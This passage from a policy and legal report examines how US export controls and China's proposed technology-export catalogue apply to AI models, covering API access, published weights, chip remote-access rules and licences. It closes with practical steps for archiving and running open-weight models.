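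The letter's legal basis was weakest for ordinary foreign users inside the United States, because covering them required a release and there does not seem to have been one. It was a little stronger for users abroad and strongest for Anthropic's own foreign engineers who worked directly with the weights. Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights would also hit these engineers hardest, possibly including some of those needed to fix the safeguards.

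### The lawsuit

One customer did go to court. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* (1:26-cv-02225) in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. The company asked the judge to vacate the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its main claim is that the directive exceeded the powers Congress gave in ECRA.

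Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. No ruling has been reported as of early December 2026, and there may never be one on the main question, because courts do not normally rule on orders that no longer bind anyone. Legion could argue that the government should not escape review by dropping an order it is free to repeat. Lutnick expressly reserved the right to bring the controls back, which would help that argument. Customers planning for another cutoff should still assume that no court will act in time, since the June restriction on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks and Legion needed 11 days just to file.

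### Sanctions and free speech

The Treasury Department has similar tools to Commerce's. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs US sanctions, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). That law covers transactions as well as exports, and OFAC's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services. Cutting off an online service is therefore more familiar to sanctions lawyers than to export control lawyers. But OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, and sanctions ordinarily name a country, a company or a person, so they suit an order against one adversary much better than an order against all foreigners.

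Sanctions law also contains the Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), which stops the president from using IEEPA to control "informational materials", a term Congress wrote with things like books and films in mind. According to the Harvard Law Review, Fable and its answers arguably qualify. Legion makes the same point in its complaint, so the court may have to decide whether the exemption limits a Commerce order at all. The argument is easier to make for text a model has written than for a service that writes it on demand. No court is known to have ruled on whether either qualifies.

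The First Amendment's protection of speech from the government underlies these exemptions and could also support a separate legal claim. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to weights because nobody can read them. People outside the United States generally cannot claim this protection, so a foreign user would need the developer or an American customer to sue.

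A developer might also argue that an order punished it for its opinions. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which did not involve export law, shows how uncertain such litigation is. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), ruled against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and called the government's record "slim". But in Washington, a split appeals panel allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

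### Why published weights are different

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, software and technology count as published once the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further, for example from an open website. With a few exceptions for encryption, published material is no longer subject to the EAR, regardless of how capable the model is or who downloads it. A letter under section 744.22 cannot restrict it, because that section covers only items subject to the EAR.

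The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also have used this exclusion for Fable, on the ground that the model was widely available. That seems doubtful, because only the service was widely available. Anthropic kept the weights secret, so the public could pass on only the model's answers.

The only US rule that put model weights on the control list left published ones alone. BIS issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips. Entry 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token of training text. By that estimate, a model that uses all of its one trillion parameters for each token would cross the line after about 17 trillion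 tokens:

6 × 10^12 parameters × 1.7 × 10^13 tokens ≈ 10^26 operations

Open-weight models were exempt even above the threshold.

Lawyers have given conflicting accounts of what became of this rule. Rozenshtein wrote that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review dates the rescission to May 2025. Mayer Brown described only a policy of not enforcing it. Mayer Brown was right at the time, as the dates show:

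- **13 January 2025.** The rule took effect, with 15 May as the main date for compliance, according to a decision by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.
- **13 May 2025.** Two days before that deadline, Commerce put out a press release announcing a planned rescission and replacement. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the GAO whether the press release was itself a rule. BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule but left its text in the regulations.
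- **31 May 2026.** BIS was still answering questions about which older licence requirements had survived its non-enforcement policy, as Holland & Knight (2026) explained to clients.
- **19 November 2026.** BIS formally removed most of the rule, including entry 4E091. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists a few provisions on chips that it kept.

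Entry 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations on 12 June 2026, although BIS was not enforcing it. Lutnick did not cite it, and it would not have solved his problem, because it controlled the transfer of weights and did not cover answers from an API.

There is now no entry for model weights on the control list. BIS could create one quickly. Mayer Brown points to category 0Y521, a holding category for new items, and suggests that BIS could publish the technical thresholds that worry it. Developers and their customers would then at least know in advance which models were at risk, which they did not in June. (Voluntary testing before release under Executive Order 14409 does not depend on any of these definitions.)

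### The November rule on remote access to chips

The rule that ended 4E091 also created a new control on remote computing. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the control's target as chips and servers, although the control is easily mistaken for one on models. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres, which BIS's old position on cloud computing allowed.

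The new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that are networked to work as one count together. An operator can also come under the rule later, if it begins serving such customers above the threshold with chips it already has.

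Companies that host open-weight models abroad are mostly unaffected, because BIS tied the control to the customer and not to the model. A firm in Frankfurt can run Kimi on American chips for European hospitals without coming near it. The model's Chinese origin is irrelevant, and so is the amount of computing the firm uses for those hospitals. But there are hosts that should take advice:

- A host that rents capacity to a Chinese developer, or to the European subsidiary of a Chinese group, may go over the threshold. Operators that already do so must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November, which is 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
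- A host in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand may find new chips harder to buy whatever it runs on them. BIS added licence requirements for those countries, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have American headquarters.
- A host that sells answers from a shared pool of chips to Chinese companies is in a grey area. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" them, and it is not obvious whether an API sale counts. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

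A small host is unlikely to reach the threshold in any of these ways. The weights of a model with 2.78 trillion parameters, at one byte each, fit in the memory of about 35 H100s, which is less than 5% of the threshold. Someone who uses a Chinese model through the developer's own API has more reason to worry, because the developer may be running it on American chips rented in a third country.

In the argument about June, the new rule counts slightly against the theory behind the Anthropic letter, though it does not rule it out. BIS restricted remote use by putting conditions on chip shipments, not by declaring remote use itself an export. An agency confident that it could already license remote access directly would have had less need to regulate it through chip shipments. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position considerably without entirely overturning it.

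### Four cases

The table is based on the rules as of early December 2026, when no published order restricted a particular model. It covers only cases where nobody involved is under sanctions or in an embargoed country.

| Case | Is the item subject to the EAR? | Is there an export or a release? | Is a licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API user in Canada | The closed model probably is | Probably not of the model; possibly of a particular answer | No, for ordinary use |
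| Foreign employee in California | The closed model probably is | Probably not by using it; probably yes by handling the weights | No, unless BIS requires one by letter or a new listing |
| US company publishing weights | Yes before publication, no afterwards | Sending them privately to a foreign partner beforehand is an export | Not for publication |
| Foreign firm holding a copy | Not if the weights are published; yes for unpublished American weights | Passing on unpublished weights to another country is a re-export | Not for published weights |

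**The API user in Canada** receives text but no part of the model. On BIS's long-standing view, nothing has been exported unless an answer contains controlled technology, and many kinds of controlled technology can go to Canada without a licence. The June letter would have covered this user anyway. She would have lost access despite having a good legal argument, because the provider controlled access and obeyed the letter.

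Whether **the foreign employee in California** receives technology depends on how she uses the model. A Brazilian nurse on a work visa who uses Claude through her hospital's account receives none, and the case for controlling her access is the weakest of all. A Brazilian engineer at Anthropic who works with the weights probably does receive technology, which would make it a deemed export to Brazil. That export needs a licence only if BIS controls the weights for Brazil. No entry on the list has done so since November, but BIS could change that immediately by letter.

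**A US company that publishes weights** takes them outside the EAR, as Amazon presumably did with Ergo on 1 December. Its licence terms matter because weights that the recipient may not pass on might not count as published. Until the files are public, they are still subject to the EAR, and BIS could try to stop the release with a letter, though no such letter is publicly known. Such a letter would avoid the argument about API access, since the weights themselves would be leaving the country, but it would be open to a much stronger free speech challenge because it would forbid publication in advance.

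A foreign firm with a copy of published weights may run them, alter them and give them to others without asking BIS, whether the developer is American or Chinese. A later order to the developer does not change that. An American company's closed weights remain subject to the EAR wherever they are, whether the firm obtained them under a private contract or somebody stole them. The same is true of an unpublished version of an open model that an American company has trained further and supplied privately. The firm's American chips also remain subject to the EAR, so it should keep its hardware records separate from its model records.

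## Working out which models Chinese export rules reach

The best open-weight models come from China, so a foreign firm that runs them has more reason to watch China's export rules than those of BIS. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports and immediately began requiring companies to register before exporting any of them. The additions were still a draft when the comment period ended on 15 November. Neither measure withdraws weights that are already public, and officials say foreigners can keep using Chinese models through an API. But the rules could affect whether and when foreigners get the weights of the next strong model.

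### The export catalogue

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) draws up the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export with the Ministry of Science and Technology. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and a restricted one needs a licence from the commerce authorities. Under China's Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, a company ordinarily applies in two stages. It first asks for permission to negotiate, and officials have 30 working days to decide. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence itself, which can take another 15 working days.

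The ministries add and remove items as industries change. In July 2025 they dropped traditional Chinese architectural techniques and added methods for making battery cathodes and extracting lithium and gallium, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. MOFCOM says such revisions are routine and that it has made them since 2001.

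The best-known revision came in August 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating, under pressure from President Trump, to sell the American business of its video app TikTok. The ministries revised the catalogue for the first time in 12 years and added systems for recommending content to individual users, the technology that made TikTok valuable. ByteDance now needed a licence to transfer its algorithm to an American buyer. It applied for one, and the sale fell through that year, partly because American courts had blocked Trump's orders against the app. The Chinese government never publicly refused the licence, but requiring one had already given it a say in the deal.

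The catalogue is one of two Chinese systems that can apply to a model. *AI 企业出海（三）* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for Chinese AI companies going abroad, describes the other, which controls dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) under the Export Control Law. The two systems only partly overlap, so a model exempt from the catalogue may still fall under the Export Control Law. The October proposals concern only the catalogue.

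### How the draft came about

Chinese officials and scholars had been discussing limits on open weights for months. At a May roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would file a notice for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the same logic to ordinary readers.

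Reuters reported on 7 July that MOFCOM had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Cheung and Wang note that officials at those meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a Financial Times report in which two sources said the ministry had discussed limiting foreign downloads of model weights and the transfer of important training data abroad, while still letting overseas customers use the models as a service. The sources said it also wanted to stop Western companies from buying China's leading start-ups.

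In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and then for keeping AI secure and controllable. Some observers took the first call as settling the matter, but Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. Ten days after the speech, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 without being stopped, one day ahead of schedule.

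As in the July reports, the October draft does not restrict foreign use of the models as a service but does cover the transfer of Chinese AI technology into foreign ownership. It is much milder on downloads than the Financial Times report had suggested, because it would let companies publish weights under a simplified licence. Company lobbying may explain some of the difference. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from the same CCTV commentary account, quotes two Beijing lawyers who took part in the consultations. They said the drafters kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry changed, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

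### What is in force now

The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, does two separate things, and some news coverage ran them together.

The first is to propose 40 additions to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing), 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and no final catalogue seems to have come out by early December. MOFCOM could issue one at any time, with different entries, so anyone signing a contract should first check whether it has.

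The second is a duty to register, which has applied since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register on a MOFCOM website before exporting any technology listed in the announcement's annex. Exports that had begun but not finished by that date count too. The duty arises in four situations:

- The company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent.
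- It licenses technology located in China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner, or whoever actually controls it, becomes a foreign entity.
- MOFCOM tells it to register, by a notice or similar means.

The third item would cover the foreign takeover of a Chinese start-up even if no file left the country. The fourth, like the American is-informed letter, lets the ministry extend the duty to a new kind of transaction without rewriting the rule. Its immediate consequence is much lighter, though, because the company has to file a form rather than obtain a licence.

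The form lists the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. The announcement mentions no approval step or waiting period. The exporter must judge whether its technology falls within the annex, according to a ministry Q&A in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A cautious company will probably register when in doubt, so the ministry will also learn more about the technology leaving China.

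Within a week, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and then published models and licensed them abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian. English-language reports such as AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, but the Chinese accounts use the word for registration. The ministry could refuse a company that needed approval, whereas registering only means telling the ministry what the company is about to do. Even so, a Chinese company may not feel free to go ahead if officials react badly to its form.

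MiniMax registered "some recently released and upcoming models" for both open release and overseas licensing, according to Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). If companies can register models in batches before launch, the registration requirement need not delay a launch.

### The thresholds for large models

Yuyuan Tantian gives three of the numerical tests in the draft: more than 10^26 computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and ability among the global top ten. It offers them as examples and does not explain whether a model has to meet one or all of them. Which rule applies makes a large difference because different models meet different tests.

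The computing test uses the same number as the abandoned American entry 4E091, and it may exclude most Chinese models. Many of them have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives:

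6 × 3.7 × 10^10 parameters × 1.48 × 10^13 tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training V3 took about 3% of the computing set as the threshold. Newer models are larger and go through more training after the first stage, but a developer would need roughly 30 times V3's computing to cross the threshold.

The size test is easier to meet if it counts all of a model's parameters, active or not. The largest Chinese open model of the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion, well over the limit. But a developer can avoid the test fairly easily by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and training it for longer.

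The ranking test is the hardest to apply. Whether even Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December, is in the top ten depends on the benchmark and on whether versions of the same model count separately, since several versions of one American model could take up half the places. A model could also need a licence on the day its developer finishes it and fall outside the test four months later, because competitors have released better ones. The ranking test does keep the control aimed at the frontier, whereas a fixed parameter threshold covers more ordinary models every year. MOFCOM says it will also remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

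If meeting one of the three tests is enough, the rules cover the largest Chinese models on size alone and perhaps the best ones on rank. If a model must meet all three, the computing test may leave very few covered. A developer whose model is near any of the thresholds would need to check how the annex combines the tests.

The draft uses other criteria besides a model's size and skill. It would restrict exports of any model, however small, that provides services after training on what Chinese law calls "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest. If the training used "core data", the most sensitive class, the draft would prohibit exports. It would restrict exports of agents above a certain level of performance and prohibit exports of those built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The draft also covers chip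 design and the fast connections between chips in large clusters.

Two entries in the draft concern hacking. One would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and the other would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The second could matter a good deal for general-purpose models. In Anthropic's tests in June, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Claude Fable 5. If the entry covers any model with that skill, it would reach models far below the other thresholds, but if it covers only specialised tools, it would hardly affect ordinary releases. The narrower reading fits better with the ministry's statement that most AI technology will remain free to export.

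### What counts as an export

The ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology leaves China. A spokesperson applied this test to the ways Chinese companies sell models abroad. The table shows the results for a restricted model once the catalogue takes effect.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells API access, runs an app or website, or sells online software built on the model | Outside the controls |
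| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

An automatic licence is a simplified licence that officials are meant to grant almost as soon as a company applies, and the ministry says exporters will "basically" be able to send the technology as soon as they report it. The same treatment would apply to joint research that uses foreign resources, to having chips manufactured abroad and to work on international standards. Technology already in the public domain, through open-source release or academic papers, would stay outside the system altogether, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

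The exemption for lightweight versions does not quite fit the basic test, because a model on a phone in Lisbon has left China. Presumably the ministry thinks a version small enough for a phone reveals little of the original. The spokesperson gave no size limit, and a good laptop can now run models that would have been near the frontier not long ago.

### Four cases

Suppose a Brazilian software company sends requests to a Chinese developer's API, and the model runs in Hangzhou. Only text crosses the border. The ministry has said that this is not an export of model technology, even if the model is restricted, so neither side needs a licence. If the developer instead serves Brazil from computers in Singapore, it must first send the weights there. It could get an automatic licence to send them to its own cloud, but it may need an ordinary licence if it rents space from a foreign cloud company,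 since the ministry's example refers to a company's own cloud. The customer in Brazil would have no duties in either case, but might notice a delay.

The weights of a new top-ten model are not public until a laboratory finishes uploading them to Hugging Face. If the model meets the draft's criteria, the laboratory should therefore register now and would need an automatic licence later. An open licence lets anyone abroad use the technology, which seems to fit the second of the four situations that trigger registration. DeepSeek and MiniMax evidently read the rule that way. The form has fields for the recipient, destination and price, which suit a public release badly because anyone in any country can download the weights for free.

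A German carmaker might want to run a Chinese model on its own servers in Stuttgart so that its designs never leave the building. If the weights are already public, its engineers can download them, and the catalogue does not apply. If the developer has kept the weights closed and the model is restricted, the developer must register now and would later need an ordinary licence, which could take 45 working days plus the time spent on the contract. The same would probably apply to a version that the developer had trained further for the carmaker and never published. A buyer of such a version should ask for a contract term specifying who applies for the licence and what happens if the authorities refuse it.

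As the German case shows, the draft would let a developer publish a restricted model to the entire world with an automatic licence, but require an ordinary one to give the same model to a single customer in Stuttgart. This is hard to defend as a security rule, because a public release reaches every recipient the government might worry about. It makes more sense as industrial policy, since open releases help Chinese developers gain users and reputation, while a private installation may give the customer access to engineers and unpublished know-how. American law makes a similar distinction between published and unpublished weights.

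Neither the registration duty nor the draft covers a model that its developer published last year. The catalogue doesn't stop a firm that holds a copy from continuing to run it or passing it on. But the exemption covers only what the developer made public. Cailian Press notes that the draft includes training methods, so a foreign partner who asks the developer how it trained the model may be requesting restricted technology, even though the weights are freely available.

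### Possession and use

The Chinese draft takes nearly the opposite approach to the American letter of June. Lutnick's letter stopped foreigners from using two models whose weights they had never held. MOFCOM has said in advance that such use is not an export of model technology, and has focused on who receives the technology itself.

On paper, the Chinese approach is clearly the safer of the two for an API customer, because the draft gives MOFCOM no ground for ordering a developer to stop answering foreign requests. But the customer still depends on a company that has to get along with the Chinese government, which can pressure the company in other ways. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after only a request from the White House, and a Chinese company would be at least as likely to comply with a request from Beijing.

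Leaving use open also benefits China, because its companies keep their foreign revenue and its models keep their foreign users. If MOFCOM later made weights harder to get and left the APIs alone, foreigners who now run Chinese models themselves would have to become customers of a service that a Chinese company could switch off. The arrangement in the Financial Times report would have had this effect, though some of the models' abilities would still have spread through distillation.

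Yuyuan Tantian presents the Chinese system as fairer than the American one because it sets measurable criteria for technologies and does not sort countries into camps. The claim about criteria has some merit. MOFCOM published a draft, took comments for a month and explained which activities it would not restrict, whereas Anthropic got a letter with no reasons. The claim about camps is less convincing. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai, and the ministry promises easier exports to members when the technology is for capacity building, sharing or joint rule-making. A country outside the organisation may therefore face a slower process for the same model.

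### A brake on open weights, or a filing formality?

People who expect China to restrict open weights can point out that until October a laboratory could publish a model without any export filing under the catalogue. It now has to register a listed model, and it will need a licence if the draft becomes law. Officials had discussed going further only three months earlier. The draft's division into free, restricted and prohibited technologies also closely resembles Chen's proposal, which would keep the most sensitive technology in China. Even an easy procedure could delay some releases, since a company that must decide for itself whether a model is restricted may hold it back during legal review.

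The other reading is that registration and automatic licensing are just paperwork. The first two companies to register finished within a week. A start-up founder told Cailian Press that smaller firms had been cautious abroad because they had to guess where the limits were, so clear rules might even increase exports. Most of this reassurance comes from the ministry, state media or unnamed people in the industry, who all have reasons to be positive. The registrations are stronger evidence, but they involve two prominent companies that the government had good reason to approve quickly.

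China also benefits from openness for now. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to them. It also helps companies whose services foreigners distrust. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said Americans "just don't accept your API", so the company had to be open to enter that market.

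An engineer at the same company gave Cheung and Wang a less persuasive argument, that publishing the weights changes little for national security. He said that few people have the computers to run such models on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has the computers, already has better models. But an attacker does not need a national computing programme, since a few dozen rented chips can run even the largest of these models. If a Chinese model were used in a serious attack on China, this argument would probably lose its force within days.

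Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is not shutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can. That seems right, and it fits the history of the catalogue. Once publishing a strong model requires a licence, the government can stop a release by withdrawing the automatic procedure or by not answering an application. It would not need a new law, and outsiders might never learn that it had intervened. For the next few months, the licence will probably be a formality. That prediction is much weaker over several years, because it depends on China still being behind in computing and on no open model causing a disaster.

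Chinese companies also close models to make money, so a fall in open releases would not prove that the government had used this power. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba offered Qwen 3 Max only through its API while publishing most of the Qwen family. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything, while its managers wanted more API revenue. Better evidence of government action would be a stalled registration, a MOFCOM notice aimed at one model, or a final catalogue that leaves out the automatic licence for open-sourcing.

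## Downloading and keeping open weights

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. If China tightens its rules, it can block the release of the next strong model, but it cannot recall the weights that are already public. Those weights help only people who have a copy and can run it. A copy fits on one hard disk, but running a model of this size around the clock costs tens of thousands of dollars a month.

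### Why nobody can recall a published model

Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, appeared on Hugging Face in July as 96 files of weights. A suitable computer needs only these and a few small supporting files to produce answers. The weights don't expire, and the software that reads them doesn't need to contact Moonshot, so the model works without a network connection. Copies are identical to the original, so files from a friend work as well as files from Moonshot.

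To recall the model, Moonshot would have to find everyone who holds the files and get them to delete every copy, and nobody has a list of those people. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (People's Daily, 2026) gives a government figure of more than 10 billion downloads for Chinese open models. The number of lasting copies must be far smaller, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and most downloads are of small models. But a recall fails if even one holder refuses and shares the files.

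Open weights protect users from being cut off only once they have downloaded the files, and do not protect them from bans by their own government. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, with 46 points on its index, but Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The best models available to download scored 32. During the weeks when K3.1 Pro's weights were unavailable, its users depended on Moonshot just as Claude's users depend on Anthropic.

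### What others can still withdraw

Hugging Face, an American model hub, can remove a model's page or block it in some countries, and the developer can delete it. That stops new downloads from that page. People can still get the files from other sites or from each other, but they need a way to check that nobody has altered the files.

A company that hosts a model can drop it because of a government order, a contract dispute or a lack of chips. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights came out, customers could go to other hosts.

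Moonshot can stop supporting a model by no longer fixing faults, answering questions or publishing new versions. A downloaded copy keeps working as before, though it slowly becomes outdated.

Someone who keeps a model's weights but rents the computers to run them can lose the computers and be left with files they cannot run. Oracle reportedly cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to Tencent under US pressure, according to a headline that appeared alongside TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) in November. Owning the chips removes this risk, but owners still need spare parts and replacements. The choice of suppliers is wider than it used to be, since K3 runs on chips from Nvidia and AMD, and Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own chips. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a set-up guide from the makers of a program for running models, recommends 32 of Huawei's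 A3 cards, compared with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips.

### Licences

A licence determines what the holder of a model may legally do with it, but cannot disable the model. The main types of licence differ mostly in how they treat large companies and certain regions.

| Licence | Examples | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek R1, Microsoft's Phi-4 | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
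| Apache 2.0 | Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 | Pass on the licence and notices, and mark changed files |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | As MIT, but very large products must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 License | Kimi K3 | As for K2, but larger companies that sell model access need a separate agreement |
| Llama 4 Community License | Meta's Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need permission; Meta grants no rights in its multimodal models to companies based in the EU |
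| Tencent Hunyuan Community License | Some earlier Tencent models | Does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are ordinary software licenses that don't restrict use by region or company size. The examples for those two are from Spokes Wiki's *Open-weight models*. American developers also use these licenses. VentureBeat reported that the San Francisco laboratory Arcee had released a 399-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0.

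The K3 licence affects who can host one of the strongest open models. Under Moonshot AI's terms, a company needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it or an affiliate sells access to language models and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. The limit appears to count all revenue, so a telephone company with one small API business could easily exceed it. Purely internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

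A carmaker that runs K3 for its own engineers therefore needs nothing from Moonshot. But the big hosting companies, which a customer would naturally turn to if Moonshot's own service stopped, need a contract that Moonshot could refuse or end, perhaps at its government's request. Smaller hosts don't need one. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the hosting company Umans, describes running the model without a partner deal.

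When a developer changes its licence terms, the new ones normally apply only to what it publishes afterwards, so users have to check the licence for each version. K2 kept its old licence when K3 came out with a stricter one. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers became more permissive in 2025. Alibaba, for example, had released some Qwen 2.5 models under research-only terms but released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0.

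Under Apache 2.0, a developer cannot revoke the licence on copies that people already hold, because the copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable. However, a holder who sues over patents in the work loses the patent rights that Apache 2.0 grants. The MIT and K3 licences do not contain the word "irrevocable", but they also give the developer no right to end them. A developer that tried to revoke one of them would have at best an arguable case against someone who had kept to the terms, and would have to sue in a court with jurisdiction over that person.

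The holder would need to show which terms came with the files, so the archive should include the licence. Other people's descriptions of a licence can be wrong. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), an otherwise careful guide from a company that rents out chips, calls the K3 licence "Modified MIT", which was the name of the K2 licence.

### Making a copy that will work

Many people who think they have saved a model have saved only the weights. The steps below use K3 as an example but also apply to K3.1 Pro and most other large models.

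1. **Download one fixed version of the whole repository.** Besides the weights, it includes the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens and back, and the configuration, which describes how the layers fit together. K3 also needs a Python program that arranges the user's text, instructions and tools into the exact format the model learned in training, as vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains. Most models use a simple text template for this.

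2. **Check the file format.** Safetensors files hold only numbers and labels. Some older formats can run hidden code when a program opens them. K3's weights are in safetensors, but the usual commands for starting the model also allow it to run custom code from the repository. Someone should read that code before the first run and then keep that exact version.

3. **Save the inference software.** This is the program that loads the weights and answers requests, such as vLLM. When K3 came out, its vLLM version worked only as a container image, a package holding the program and most of what it depends on, and some of the parts were pre-release versions. A website may not offer the same package two years later. Tabbit, a short deployment guide, recommends recording the image's digest (a fingerprint of its exact contents), the chip model and the driver version. The driver's installer is worth saving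 too, because it is not part of the container.

4. **Save the licence and the model card.** The model card is the developer's description of the model and its settings. A note of the download date and the version number should go with them.

5. **Record checksums.** A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and with a method such as SHA-256 any change to the file changes the number. Compare the results with those on the official page while it still exists, and keep the list apart from the files. Matching checksums prove that a copy is what the developer published, but they cannot show that the developer's own file is safe.

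6. **Put a second copy somewhere else.** It should be in another building and outside the cloud account that holds the first, since closing one account could otherwise destroy both. K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, so copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours. Recomputing the checksums once a year will reveal a failing disk.

7. **Test it with the network disconnected.** Start the model from the stored files on a machine that cannot reach the internet. Software often fetches a missing file without telling the user, and this test makes it fail visibly. Then run a fixed set of real tasks and save the answers for later comparison.

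Organisations are most likely to skip the last step, because few own a machine large enough to run K3, but they can rent one. At late November prices, renting eight B300 chips for four hours cost about $350, a small expense for checking whether any files are missing.

### How much hardware a model needs

The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each one. Developers can save space by storing each parameter less precisely, though this usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

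| Precision | Bytes per parameter | 1 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters (K3 and K3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB | 5.6 TB |
| 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB | 2.8 TB |
| 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 1.4 TB |

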